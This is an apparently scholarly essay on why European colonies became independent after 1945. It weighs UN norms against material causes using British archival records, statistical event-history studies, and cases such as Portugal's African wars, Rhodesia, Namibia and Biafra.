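In January 1959 the colonial secretary and the governors of British East Africa met at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. They thought that Tanganyika might become independent in about 1970 and Kenya in about 1975. Tanganyika became independent in December 1961 and Kenya in December 1963, roughly ten years ahead of those estimates.

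Economic interests do not explain Britain's withdrawal from its colonies well. In 1957 Harold Macmillan asked for something like a profit and loss account for each colony, and officials reported that the economic arguments for staying and for leaving were about even. They also warned that it would be discreditable for Britain to cut ties abruptly.

Violence in the colonies explains Britain's faster withdrawal from Africa better than UN pressure does. In March 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp in Kenya beat eleven prisoners to death, and the governor of Nyasaland declared a state of emergency. In July an official inquiry described Nyasaland as, for the time being, a police state. Iain Macleod, who became colonial secretary that October, later wrote that he had deliberately speeded up independence because any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. Officials also worried, in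 a 1959 government paper on Africa's next ten years, that reluctance to grant independence would turn Africans towards the Soviet Union and that haste would leave openings for communists. Shame certainly played a part, since Hola was a scandal, but the debate that hurt the government took place in the House of Commons, not at the UN.

The American historian of the British Empire Wm. Roger Louis has written most directly about London's view of the UN. His essay "Public Enemy Number One" describes how senior British officials, after the Suez crisis of 1956, came to see the organization as a Frankenstein's monster that they had helped create and could no longer control. His earlier book, *Imperialism at Bay*, covers the Anglo-American bargaining over the UN Charter's chapters on dependent territories. Hanzawa builds on that work, arguing that Britain's plan for an orderly withdrawal depended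 on keeping the UN out of its colonies, and that this became impossible in 1960.

The British files from that autumn show how alarmed officials were. In August the ambassador to the UN, Pierson Dixon, predicted that anticolonialism would be "the central problem for us". In September Hilton Poynton, the senior civil servant at the Colonial Office, wrote to the colonial governors that the international climate had become "a more decisive factor" in their territories' problems. Dixon's successor, Patrick Dean, was calmer at first. On 17 November he still expected things to go on much as before, because the Asian and African delegations had kept their draft declaration secret from the British. Six days later he suggested that Britain might one day do better to leave the UN. On 25 November the Cabinet found the draft "wholly unacceptable" and learned that Britain probably could not even get it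 modified. New Zealand, one of only two countries that had supported Britain over Suez without joining the invasion, decided to vote for it. Macmillan wrote "terrible" in the margin of the telegram. He had just used up his influence with Eisenhower to get the Americans to abstain.

The papers of early 1961 give a reason for this distress. A Foreign Office memorandum of February stated that Britain's essential interest in its remaining colonies was its own authority, above all in deeply divided ones such as Kenya, Uganda and the Rhodesias. If the UN had supervised Nigeria, the memorandum argued, Nigerian leaders would have had to appeal to New York against every compromise they disliked, and Britain could probably never have built the federation. Macmillan, who feared a repeat of the Congo crisis in a British colony, made the same point to the Americans in March. He warned that the UN would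 become "a further court of appeal" and that colonial politicians would stop accepting British arbitration.

These officials were afraid of losing control of the negotiations, which the UN could cause without sending troops. They were not admitting that colonial rule was wrong. The mechanism still fits norm theory reasonably well, because a local politician's appeal to the UN gave him leverage only if other governments were likely to take his side.

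Hanzawa goes further and concludes that Britain had no viable option except to "jettison" its colonies as quickly as it could. The documents he quotes do not quite establish this, since none of them shows a minister bringing forward a date because of the UN. In March 1961 the British ambassador in Washington told the Americans that his government wanted to keep the UN out "during the next few years" while it dealt with the last major problems, which sounds more like a request for time than a decision to leave quickly. The chronology also counts against his conclusion, because Macleod conceded an African majority in Kenya's legislature in February 1960, seven months before the Assembly session that caused the alarm. Fear of the UN better explains why Britain did not slow down again afterwards, when the negotiations over Kenya and central Africa proved as difficult as expected.

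Portugal took part in the same UN debates but kept its colonies. Hanzawa argues that the effect of the pressure depended on how each government saw itself, and that Britain's political elite did not consider open defiance of the majority practical. That may be true, but one can't demonstrate it from the British files alone.

### Did Britain trade empire for influence?

Louis and Robinson (1994) argue in *The Imperialism of Decolonization* that Britain could not have held its empire after 1945 without American money and military protection, so the two governments in effect ran it as partners. As the Cold War spread, both came to think that friendly independent governments would keep Asians and Africans on the Western side better than colonial rule could. On their account, Britain mostly exchanged formal rule for influence rather than giving up its empire, and the United States backed the exchange.

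The argument draws on a much older one that Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher made in 1953 about Britain's "informal empire" in the nineteenth century. *Informal Empire*, an article on the history of the term, defines it as British political influence, "sometimes to the point of control", in places where Britain had no formal sovereignty.

The thesis has a lot in its favour. It explains why Washington rescued Hatta's republic and was patient with Britain in most places. It also explains Suez, when Britain acted without the United States, which stopped it within days by refusing to support the pound. The Assembly condemned the invasion by 64 votes to 5, but most historians think the run on sterling did more to stop it. In both Indonesia and French Africa, the departing power kept a good deal, at least for a few years.

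One reply is that Louis and Robinson describe the trade accurately but leave out that it made sense only because formal rule had become discreditable. Colonies would not have driven Africans towards Moscow if Africans, and the governments that spoke for them in New York, had thought colonial rule normal. Smith and Jeppesen (2017), in *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa*, describe two pressures in the late 1950s. The costs of empire seemed to be overtaking the benefits, and global institutions gave its opponents new forums and vocabularies for attacking its legitimacy. Thomas and Thompson (2018), in *Rethinking Decolonization*, call this attack the "moral disarmament of imperialism" and regard it as the strategy chosen by people who could not win by force.

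Robinson's own earlier work suggests an answer. He and Gallagher had argued that Victorian governments already preferred influence to rule wherever influence would do, when hardly anyone in London thought colonies disgraceful. A preference for the cheaper method doesn't need a norm to explain it. But the Victorians kept the colonies they had, and usually added to them when influence failed, whereas Macmillan's government was giving colonies up, some of them before it had any confidence in the successor. Something that changed between 1900 and 1960 must explain the difference, and colonialism's loss of respectability is a strong candidate. American power is another, and the two are hard to separate because the Americans disliked European colonies partly on principle.

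The reply is more persuasive about the terms of the exchange than about when it happened. Formal rule had been becoming less respectable since at least 1945, yet in early 1959 British officials still thought they could keep Kenya for another sixteen years.

### What the files leave out

Officials write to persuade, so their records may not show their real reasons. Macmillan and his ambassador wanted American votes, which gave them good reason to exaggerate the dangers of UN interference when they described them to the Americans. Poynton was writing to governors, many of whom disliked the new pace, and blaming "the international climate" was a tactful way to tell them that London had made up its mind. Conversely, a minister who privately thought colonial rule indefensible might get further with the Treasury by talking about costs.

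A norm that everyone takes for granted is even harder to detect, because officials don't record discussions of options that nobody would propose. By 1960 no one in the British Cabinet was suggesting the annexation of new territory in Africa. That silence is a sign of how much had changed since the 1880s, but a historian has no document to cite for it. Comparing what officials felt they had to explain at different dates helps somewhat. The Colonial Office had not answered Azikiwe's memorandum in 1943, but in 1960 its senior civil servant was writing a long letter to every governor about opinion abroad.

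Connelly warns against relying on one state's archives, which he writes reveal "nothing so much as its self-perceptions and conceits". He could learn from American files how American officials saw Algeria, but he had to go to Paris and Tunis to learn what effects their actions had. The same warning applies to the British evidence, because most of it comes from people who assumed that the pace of withdrawal was theirs to decide.

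Historians have to judge British ministers' motives from an incomplete set of papers. In 1961 Macleod instructed colonial governments not to leave their successors any papers that might embarrass Britain, and officials burned many files and shipped others home. The British government did not admit until 2011 that it still held thousands of the shipped files, from 37 former colonies. The instruction itself is decent evidence that ministers cared how colonial rule would look to others.

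## Statistical studies of when colonies became independent

The Dutch, French and British files explain a few well-documented decisions, but they reveal little about why Gabon or Fiji became independent when it did. Statistical studies cover many more territories, but they estimate only what made independence more or less likely in a given year. Most use event-history analysis, the method medical researchers use to study survival, but treat independence rather than death as the event.

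### A small invented example

Suppose a researcher follows an empire's twelve colonies for eight years. Each colony supplies one observation, a colony-year, for every year that it starts under foreign rule, and drops out after it becomes independent. Nine colonies become independent during the eight years. The three that remain under foreign rule still count, because years in which nothing happened are also evidence. Together the twelve colonies supply 60 colony-years, which the researcher sorts by whether a neighbouring territory had recently become independent.

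| | Colony-years | Independences | Chance per year | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newly independent neighbour | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4 to 36 (0.11) |
| A newly independent neighbour | 20 | 5 | 25% | 5 to 15 (0.33) |

The odds of independence are the number of colony-years that ended in independence divided by the number that did not. A newly independent neighbour triples these odds, which gives an odds ratio of 3. Statistical tables usually report the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, here 1.10, as a coefficient. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio again.

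The tripling might be misleading, because most of the colony-years in the second row may come late in the period, when the empire was bankrupt and leaving everywhere. The researcher can check this by comparing colonies in the same year, since some will have independent neighbours and others will not. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of anything that affects every colony at once, such as the ruler's bankruptcy or a worldwide norm.

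### Strang and the 1960 Declaration

In 1990 the American sociologist David Strang published an event-history study of colonial dependencies between 1870 and 1987. He found that decolonization accelerated after the 1960 Declaration. It was also faster when one power dominated the world economy and when other colonies of the same empire had already become independent, and slower when the ruling state had a strong navy. Wimmer and Feinstein (2010) summarize these results in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* and dispute some of them.

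Decolonization accelerated more after 1960 than is apparent from the yearly totals of new UN members, because far fewer colonies remained by then. About 95 former dependencies joined the UN between 1946 and 2002, according to its membership records. For each year, the table counts joining the UN as independence and divides the number of dependencies that joined by the number that had not yet joined.

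| Where 1960 is counted | Yearly rate before | Yearly rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the earlier period | 2.4% | 5.7% | 2.4 times |
| In the later period | 1.2% | 7.9% | 6.6 times |

The first row is the fairer test because the seventeen newcomers of 1960 had all become independent before the vote. Even in that row, the rate more than doubled. This calculation leaves out territories that never became independent, but adding thirty of them would lower both rates and still leave the second about twice the first. So Strang's finding is plausible, and the raw totals understate the change.

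Even so, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the Declaration's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Macleod had already sped up British withdrawal in Africa, France was giving up Algeria, and each colony that became independent made the neighbouring ones harder to keep.

### The colony's age made almost no difference

In *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, Strang (1991) found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly with the calendar date but hardly at all with how long a territory had been a colony. For example, Jamaica had been British since 1655 and Uganda since 1894, yet both became independent in 1962.

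Colonial governments said they were preparing territories for self-government. If colonies became independent when that preparation was complete, older colonies should have had a higher rate of independence. Strang concludes that the main causes of decolonization were outside the colonies: a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial argument, and the spread of independence within and between empires.

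Only the second of these is clearly a norm. The Second World War and the shortage of dollars were also outside causes. A colony's age is a crude measure of conditions inside it, since a territory could be under foreign rule for two centuries before anyone founded a nationalist party.

In his 1992 article *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation*, Strang explains why ideas mattered without relying on the UN. He argues that popular sovereignty at home undermined empire abroad. Under an absolute king, people in the capital and in the colonies are all subjects. But a state that claims to rule in the name of its people has to explain why the colonized are not part of that people. Such states also tended to set up colonial legislatures, where local politicians could challenge this exclusion.

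Strang (1994), in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, adds that these governments would not give colonized people full membership but disliked crushing movements that used Western political ideas. De Gaulle raised the same difficulty when he asked about absorbing ten million Algerian Muslims. If Strang is right, the most important norm in Paris or London may have been the one on which the government based its own authority.

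### Wimmer and Feinstein's 145 territories

Wimmer and Feinstein followed 145 territories from 1816 until each became a nation-state, or until 2001 if it did not. They used 2001 borders throughout, so their data include Poland even in years when it was divided among three empires. They count a territory as a nation-state once it controls its own foreign policy and has a constitution that bases the state on a nation of equal citizens. This definition is broader than decolonization and includes the revolts against Spain in the 1820s, the breakup of the Soviet Union, and the end of absolute monarchy in countries that had never been colonized.

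They tested several theories, and their main model produced these results:

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Change in the yearly odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each nation-state created in the same empire in the past five years | 0.124 | +13% |
| Each nation-state created next door in the past five years | 0.512 | +67% |
| Each war elsewhere in the empire in the past year | 0.297 | +35% |
| Each war in the territory in the past year | 0.481 | +62% |
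| A national organization exists | 1.087 | About three times as high |
| Ten more years since the first such organization | 0.07 | +7% |

These are changes in odds, so their effect on the yearly chance of a new nation-state depends on how high that chance already was. Across the dataset, roughly one territory-year in a hundred ended with a new nation-state. A 67 per cent increase in the odds raises a yearly chance of 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, and a chance of 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

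The effect of other independences in the same empire looks small compared with that of neighbours, but it accumulates because an empire can lose many territories in five years. Three recent independences raise a colony's odds of independence by 45 per cent, and ten make the odds about three and a half times as high. A French colony in West Africa at the start of 1960 was roughly in the first situation.

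Dependencies of stronger states, by contrast, were less likely to become independent. A dependency's odds of independence fell by about 5 per cent for each extra percentage point of the world's military and economic resources that its ruling state held.

Wimmer and Feinstein interpret these results as a struggle for power, in which nationalists succeed when they have had time to organize, when war weakens the ruler, and when nearby successes give them allies and an example. Most of the results also hold when they compare each territory only with itself at other dates, so fixed features such as location cannot explain them. Wars unrelated to nationalism also raised nationalists' odds of success, so colonies winning independence by fighting cannot fully explain the effect of war.

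Economic and social development, including railways and literacy, did not make the creation of a nation-state reliably more likely. Colonial officials who called a territory unready were thinking partly of its literacy, so the literacy result agrees with Strang's result on age.

In 2007 the political scientist Philip Roeder studied 336 provinces and colonies between 1901 and 2000 and reached a partly different conclusion. He found that territories with their own governments were more likely to become nation-states, because local leaders could use those institutions against the centre. Wimmer and Feinstein found no such effect, and they object to Roeder's sample. It includes the Ottoman provinces of Bulgaria, Crete and Samos, for instance, but none of the ordinary Ottoman provinces that never became states. Leaving out such failures makes self-government look more effective than it was.

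### Why they could not measure a worldwide norm

Wimmer and Feinstein tested for worldwide influence by counting how many nation-states existed in each year. If the nation-state was spreading as a global standard, each new one should have made the next more likely. The coefficient was –0.025, which taken literally means each additional nation-state lowered the odds of another by about 2.5 per cent, a result they rightly call meaningless.

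As in the invented example, every territory has the same worldwide count in a given year, so comparing Kenya with Angola in 1961 can't show the count's effect. The count varies only from year to year, and it rises through most of the period. Wimmer and Feinstein also had to allow for other changes over two centuries, which they did with two curves based on the calendar year. The count's correlation with one of these curves is 0.95, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly, so the model can barely separate their effects.

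They also tested the number of international organizations to which a territory's ruler belonged, and found no clear effect. That count is a poor measure of pressure over colonies, because every British colony gets Britain's number, whether the General Assembly was debating that colony or had never mentioned it.

A better measure alone would not solve the problem. In *The norm of decolonization*, Goertz (1994) defines the norm as a right of dependent territories to self-determination and eventually to independence. He describes it as part of the context in which all states act, not as an attribute of any one of them. That is a sensible description of a norm, but a comparison between territories cannot detect a context that all states share. Wimmer and Feinstein therefore have no evidence for a worldwide effect and no good evidence against one.

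### The unexplained surge of 1956–1965

Wimmer and Feinstein's time curves are flat until the Second World War and rise steeply after it. They refuse to attribute the rise to the UN, as a supporter of norm theory could, because doing so assumes that the UN's founding caused whatever came after it. They list other possible causes: American power, a growing world economy in which small states could survive, and the declining popularity of empire in Britain and France. This decline may or may not have been related to opinion elsewhere.

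Their objection is sound, but the surge still needs an explanation. In another version of the model, they replaced the curves with separate periods of about a decade. After allowing for wars, neighbours, national organizations and the ruler's power, the odds in 1956–1965 were still about three times those in 1946–1955. Apart from 1956–1965, only the periods after 1985, when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, differed clearly from the starting years of 1816–1820.

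This pattern counts against the view that the UN Charter was decisive, since the decade right after it was not exceptional. It is also a problem for Wimmer and Feinstein's theory. They acknowledge that Britain and France planned and eventually supported their own departure from sub-Saharan Africa, and that the theory does not predict "a lack of willingness to use one's power". A norm against colonial rule would produce this unwillingness, but so would a calculation that the colonies were no longer worth the cost, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

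They suggest that the data may be too coarse. The model lags each variable by one year, so it can't capture any influence between independences in the same year. Fourteen French territories in Africa became independent in 1960, for example, and the model treats none of them as having affected the others.

Strang's 1991 study reported a worldwide effect, measured by the number of colonies that had already become independent. Wimmer and Feinstein point out that this effect disappears when the years after 1955 are excluded. A norm theorist could answer that a cascade should appear only after enough states have accepted the norm. That is fair, but the evidence for a worldwide effect then comes mostly from one wave of independences, and anything else that drove that wave would produce the same result.

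### Splitting the data at 1945

In *Globalization, Nation-State, and International Organizations*, the sociologist Xue Li (2015) argues that empires were still a legitimate form of government before 1945, so nobody should expect a worldwide norm to appear in an average over two centuries. Li analyzed the same data separately for 1816–1945 and 1946–2001.

| Circumstance | Wimmer and Feinstein, 1816–2001 | Li, 1946–2001 |
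|---|---|---|
| Each nation-state in the world | No usable result | +4% |
| Each recent one in the same empire | +13% | No clear effect |
| Each recent one next door | +67% | +119% |
| Each war elsewhere in the empire | +35% | No clear effect after 1949 |
| Each war in the territory | +62% | No clear effect |

Li also found that, from 1950 onward, each additional nation-state in the world raised a dependency's odds of becoming one by about 10 per cent, but had no clear effect on countries that already governed themselves. This is the strongest part of the case for the norm explanation, because a norm against colonial rule should affect colonies in particular.

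However, Li's way of handling time makes the result hard to trust, because the curves in these models follow the time since the last event instead of the calendar year. The worldwide count may therefore reflect anything else that grew after 1945, including the cost of holding colonies. The effect is also suspiciously large. At 10 per cent per state, the seventeen new UN members of 1960 would have multiplied the odds for every remaining dependency by five.

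Li got a similar result by counting ties to international non-governmental organizations. But the number of ties correlates so closely with the number of nation-states (0.96) that Li could not include both in the same model. Data were also missing for many years, which Li filled in by assuming steady growth between the known ones.

Li and Alexander Hicks published a version of this analysis in 2016. Wimmer and Feinstein were not persuaded and replied in *Still No Robust Evidence for World Polity Theory* (2016). World polity theory is the sociological theory that a shared world culture makes states resemble one another.

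Li split the data at 1945 for a theoretical reason, and the choice was reasonable. The split makes the effects of war look less general than they do in Wimmer and Feinstein's main model. Wimmer and Feinstein's own results are partly consistent with this, since wars inside a territory had no clear effect after 1914. Both studies find an effect of neighbours. The worldwide effect is less secure than the effects of war or neighbours because it depends on a contestable choice about how to model time.

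### Decades instead of territories

The most recent study supports an acceleration after 1960, but its design is much weaker. Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, treats the whole world as one case and observes it once every ten years. The number of sovereign states rises from 36 in 1820 to 195 in 2020. Papanikos combines income per person, literacy and human rights into an index of development. When he adds this index to the model, the general upward trend disappears, but a faster rise after 1960 remains. He takes this as consistent with changing international norms.

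There are only 21 observations, and only a few come after 1960. Researchers can't use the data to distinguish a change in norms from the Cold War or the decline of British and French power, and the later observations also include the breakup of the Soviet Union. Papanikos says the results do not establish definitive causal effects.

His finding on development also conflicts with the studies of individual territories. Wimmer and Feinstein found that more literate territories did not become nation-states sooner. Literacy and the number of states both rose over two centuries, so they are correlated in world totals, as any two things that grew over the same period would be. The comparison of territories is therefore better evidence on this question.

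Another reason to doubt human rights as a control is that independence itself changed the rights of hundreds of millions of people. The index may therefore partly measure the result it is supposed to explain.

### The missing islands

Wimmer and Feinstein left out territories smaller than 20,000 square kilometres, except Bahrain, Cyprus, the Gambia, Kuwait, Mauritius and Qatar. This removed about thirty former dependencies, most of which were islands and nearly all of which became independent after the 1960 vote. They also left out eight larger territories, including Lesotho, Equatorial Guinea and Namibia, because they had no literacy figures for them. Together, these exclusions removed about fifteen of the roughly 39 former dependencies that joined the UN between 1961 and 1975.

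A norm's effect should be easiest to see in these places, because most had no war and little to attract a superpower. The six exceptions are a poor substitute for the rest, since three are Gulf monarchies with oil or gas and Cyprus had an armed revolt. The absence of Equatorial Guinea and Namibia matters especially because the UN was unusually active in both.

Adding the missing territories would probably weaken the link between independence and local war. It might also weaken the effect of neighbours, because many islands have none. But it would not solve the problem of the worldwide count, which is the same for small territories as for large ones.

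Wimmer and Feinstein's dataset also leaves out territories that never became states, such as Western Sahara, because it uses the borders of 2001. They answer that such cases are few, and report that their results hardly changed when they added the provinces of today's federal states as possible future countries. This check is more reassuring about places like Nigeria's provinces than about the small dependencies still on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories.

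### Does independence spread within an empire because of a norm?

The effect of recent independences in the same empire may work partly through norms. Ghana's independence in 1957 gave Nigerian politicians an example and an ally, and made it harder for Britain to tell Nigerians that Africans were not ready to govern themselves. The first two effects concern power, while the third concerns which reasons for refusing independence are acceptable. Wimmer and Feinstein's own theory includes something like the third effect, since they say that new nation-states make the old regime less legitimate.

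They consider whether the spread within empires is just a local effect of worldwide pressure. Their main answer is that it was already visible before 1915, when worldwide pressure was much weaker. In those years each recent nation-state in the same empire raised the odds by about 35 per cent, compared with 14 per cent after 1914. This shows that independence can spread through an empire without a UN, but not that it spread in the same way in 1960, when the colonies and their rulers were also arguing in the General Assembly.

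Wimmer (2021) has since described the world as overlapping domains with limited connections to one another, and argues that cultural and organizational models spread within them. An empire could be one such domain. If so, a norm might reach Senegal through Paris and Conakry without appearing as a worldwide effect.

Another, simpler explanation is that a government that decides to give up its empire will release several colonies within a few years. Earlier departures will then predict later ones even if neither nationalist activity nor norms spread from one colony to the next. De Gaulle's change of policy in December 1959 had roughly this effect. Such a decision could also explain the apparent effect of neighbours where neighbouring territories had the same ruler, as they did across most of French West Africa.

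A better test would use a form of pressure that differed between colonies in the same year, such as the number of Assembly resolutions about each one or whether its inhabitants had the right to petition the UN. Neither Wimmer and Feinstein nor Li did this. This test would also have a problem, because the UN focused most on territories that were already in conflict.

### Democracy and colonial wars

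A norm might have affected whether colonies became independent peacefully, even if it had little effect on when they did. *Letting go without a fight* (Goldsmith and He 2008) studied whether imperial states went to war with colonies that were becoming independent between 1900 and 1994. Democratic imperial states were significantly less likely to do so. Whether the colony had democratic institutions made no significant difference.

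Legal and parliamentary limits on the executive seem to have produced most of this effect, with public opinion and party competition contributing less. This partly supports Strang's view that empire was hard to reconcile with the ruling country's own institutions. But a parliament can stop a war for financial as well as moral reasons.

War was also more likely when the colony was nearly as strong as its ruler, and less likely when the empire was in decline. The link with decline would fit if weakened governments withdrew without a fight because they lacked the means to stay.

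Democracies tended to be less likely to fight to keep their colonies, but there were large exceptions, including the Netherlands in Indonesia and France in Indochina and Algeria. There were also only a few imperial states, and the same dictatorship fought all three of Portugal's wars, in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to the type of government rather than the histories of particular countries.

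Strang also found that colonies of democracies became independent sooner, but Wimmer and Feinstein could not confirm this in their larger dataset. Democracy in the colonizing country may therefore have made a colonial war less likely without bringing independence earlier.

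## Territories where the norm failed or was not applied

Large datasets can't separate the effect of a worldwide norm from the effects of everything else that changed after 1945, but comparing a few territories closely can sometimes do better. The useful cases are those where norms and material causes would lead to different outcomes. Portugal, Rhodesia's white settlers and South Africa defied the UN majority for years. Katanga, Biafra, West Papua and Western Sahara had people willing to fight for a separate state, and most governments either opposed them or ignored them. Some small islands became independent with no war and little popular demand.

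### Portugal and the provinces

In 1951, four years before Portugal joined the UN, António Salazar's dictatorship prepared its defence by revising the constitution and renaming the colonies "provinces". A later UN paper found that the main provisions of the old colonial laws had survived under new titles. Portugal was one of sixteen countries admitted together in December 1955 in a bargain between East and West. Duarte Silva (1995), in *O litígio entre Portugal e a ONU (1960-1974)*, recounts that the Secretary-General sent all sixteen the customary letter in February 1956, asking whether they administered any non-self-governing territories. Portugal answered that it had none.

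In *Portugal and the UN*, Reis calls the country a "rogue state" for maintaining this denial for almost two decades. Even so, its diplomats behaved as norm theory expects of holdouts. They avoided the charge of colonialism, rather than defending colonialism, by claiming that Portugal was a single nation spread over several continents. The claim also had some effect on the law. In September 1961, six months after the revolt in northern Angola, the government abolished the legal class of "natives" and made all Angolans citizens. The revolt explains this reform at least as well as the UN debates do, and few Africans gained a vote from it.

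The UN majority against Portugal grew from 69 to 78 per cent of the membership between 1960 and 1973, but the number of governments voting no also rose, so Portugal did not become steadily more isolated. The UN General Assembly's *Transmission of information under Article 73 e of the Charter* (1960) gives the vote on Resolution 1542, which rejected the Portuguese position, as 68 to 6 with 17 abstentions. In December 1973, four months before the dictatorship fell, the vote on the General Assembly's *Question of Territories under Portuguese administration* (1973) was 105 to 8 with 16 abstentions. Belgium moved from voting no to abstaining, while Bolivia moved from yes to no.

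The United States, Portugal's most important ally, voted against it in the Security Council in March 1961. The Kennedy administration then softened its policy as the lease on its airbase in the Azores neared expiry. The Nixon administration valued the same base and refused to support an arms embargo. *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s*, which uses American and British diplomatic records, quotes a conversation in which Henry Kissinger dismissed a plan to endorse more self-determination in Africa as "absolute nonsense". Nixon replied that the continent already had 42 countries, which he thought ridiculous.

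UN condemnation probably helped the movements fighting Portugal more than it changed the Portuguese government's views. From 1967 the Decolonization Committee urged governments to support the liberation movements. Sweden's parliament approved aid to such movements in 1969, partly on the ground that the UN had taken a clear stand. In September 1973 the movement in Guinea-Bissau declared independence, and the General Assembly welcomed the new state by 93 votes to 7 while Portuguese troops still held its capital.

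Portugal's colonial wars brought down its dictatorship. Fighting had spread from Angola to Guinea in 1963 and to Mozambique in 1964. By the early 1970s Portugal, with fewer than nine million people, had about 150,000 soldiers in Africa and was spending about 40 per cent of its budget on defence. In February 1974 General António de Spínola, who had commanded in Guinea, published a book arguing that the wars had no military solution. Junior officers overthrew the government on 25 April.

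Spínola, the first president after the coup, wanted a federation with the colonies. The guerrillas refused, many soldiers would no longer fight, and in July the new government recognized the colonies' right to independence. At first neither Lisbon nor the movements wanted the UN involved in their talks. All five African colonies were independent by November 1975, including Cape Verde and São Tomé, which had seen no guerrilla war. Portugal had no respectable reason to deny these two the principle it had accepted for Angola, but it also had little reason to stay, so even they are only modest evidence of the norm's influence.

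### Rhodesia's unrecognized independence

In Rhodesia the UN tried to stop a colony from becoming independent. The white minority, about one person in twenty, had governed itself under the British Crown since 1923. In November 1965 it declared independence to avoid majority rule. The settlers had a working administration, an army and a budget, so they met the older standard of statehood that Jackson describes. Yet no state recognized them, not even South Africa or Portugal, which helped them in almost every other way. By contrast, the UN had admitted the Congo five years earlier, during a mutiny.

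The Security Council imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions on Rhodesia in December 1966 and extended them to nearly all trade in 1968. The Rhodesian economy still grew for several years because goods moved through South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique. Mozambique's independence in 1975 did more damage than the sanctions had done alone, since it closed a trade route and gave guerrillas a long border to cross. South Africa, which wanted calmer neighbours, also began to press the settlers to reach an agreement.

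Other governments' refusal to recognize Rhodesia mattered most at the end. In April 1979 the settlers' leader, Ian Smith, held an election that produced a Black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, but left whites in control of the army and the civil service. Margaret Thatcher was inclined to accept the result. African governments were not, and Nigeria nationalized BP's local assets just before a Commonwealth summit that August. Britain then organized talks that included the guerrilla leaders, and Rhodesia became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980. The war had forced Smith to concede some power, and he could not stop there because other governments refused to recognize Muzorewa's government.

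### Namibia and the ten-year delay

South Africa defied the General Assembly's 1966 decision to end its mandate over South West Africa, and then the World Court's 1971 opinion. It also used the language of self-determination for its own purposes, offering the territory's ethnic groups separate "homelands", as it was doing with its own Black population. When South Africa declared its first domestic homeland, Transkei, independent in 1976, no other state recognized it.

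In 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for a ceasefire and UN-supervised elections in Namibia. South Africa accepted it in principle, then delayed for ten years while it fought the South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO) and sent troops into Angola. The Reagan administration supported part of the delay by linking Namibia's independence to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. In 1988, short of foreign credit and after heavy fighting with the Cubans, South Africa agreed to leave Namibia. Namibia voted in November 1989 and became independent the following March, largely on the terms of the 1978 plan.

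The UN had therefore decided the form of the settlement long before it had any control over the timing. Without the UN plan, South Africa might well have handed power to a friendly local government that excluded SWAPO, as it had tried to do.

### Why new states defended colonial borders

From the 1960s onward, a people claiming independence had to pass the salt-water test and also be the whole population of a colony, within the borders its ruler had drawn. Subandrio, a former Indonesian foreign minister, explained that the right to self-determination belonged to "the entire population of a colony as a unit" and not to ethnic groups within it. This rule reversed the approach of the 1919 peace settlement in Europe.

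African governments adopted the border rule in July 1964, when the Organization of African Unity, meeting in Cairo, pledged to respect the frontiers that existed at independence. Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land from their neighbours, rejected the pledge.

The rule against changing colonial borders protected African governments from each other, because almost every African state contained groups that might have claimed a state of their own. A government that armed its neighbour's secessionists could expect the neighbour to do the same. The new leaders had also only just taken over courts, tax offices and police forces organised within those borders. Their first experience of secession was Katanga, which made secession look like a way of continuing colonial rule.

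The province of Katanga held most of the Congo's copper. Its leader, Moïse Tshombe, declared it independent in July 1960, eleven days after the Congo became independent. Belgian officers ran his army, and the Belgian mining company Union Minière paid him its taxes. No state recognized Katanga, and in January 1963 UN troops ended the secession by force. Many people in the north of the province had opposed Tshombe from the start, but the UN never held a vote to find out what Katangans as a whole wanted.

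Biafra is harder to dismiss as a foreign project. Mobs and soldiers in northern Nigeria killed thousands of Igbo people in 1966, and more than a million fled to the Eastern Region, which declared independence as Biafra in May 1967. Britain and the Soviet Union both armed Nigeria, while France secretly helped Biafra. Five states recognized Biafra, including Tanzania, where Nyerere argued that a government that could not protect a people had lost its claim to rule them. Azikiwe, who had written the memorandum on the Atlantic Charter in 1943, served as a Biafran envoy before returning to the Nigerian side in 1969. By the time Biafra surrendered in January 1970, between half a million and three million people had died, mostly of hunger.

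That month the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, told reporters that the organization had never accepted "the principle of secession" of part of a member state, and that he believed it never would. This slightly overstated the UN's record, because the UN had seated Senegal in 1960 after it left the Mali Federation and Syria in 1961 after it left its union with Egypt, although both were returning to earlier borders.

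Biafra also shows why some people sincerely defended the rule that new states should keep their colonial borders. Perhaps two-fifths of the people in the Eastern Region were not Igbo, and many of them did not want to live in Biafra, so an independent Biafra might have faced secessions of its own. But that is at least as good a reason to ask people what they want as it is to keep a border, and the new states generally preferred to keep the existing borders.

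Bangladesh became an exception to the rule in 1971, after the Pakistani army killed huge numbers of people there. *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* calls it the only successful secession of the Cold War and lists its unusual advantages. India separated Bangladesh from the rest of the country, Bangladesh had most of Pakistan's population, its leading party had won the national election, and the Indian army intervened. Even then, only the Soviet Union and its allies supported India in the UN votes.

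Some overseas colonies also lost their claim to self-determination. After China objected to listing Hong Kong and Macau as colonies, the General Assembly approved their removal from the list in November 1972. The United Nations *Yearbook* records that Britain then stopped sending information about Hong Kong because doing so no longer served any useful purpose. Hong Kong had about four million inhabitants, more than dozens of member states.

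### Lydia Walker's states-in-waiting

In *States-in-Waiting* (2024), the historian Lydia Walker studies peoples whom these restrictions left out. Her main cases come from South Asia and southern Africa, and include Katanga, Namibia and the Nagas of north-eastern India. A movement inside a newly independent state had no colonial power to negotiate with and usually no government to speak for it at the UN. It depended on private advocates, such as clergymen, pacifists and journalists, who could arrange access but had loyalties and aims of their own.

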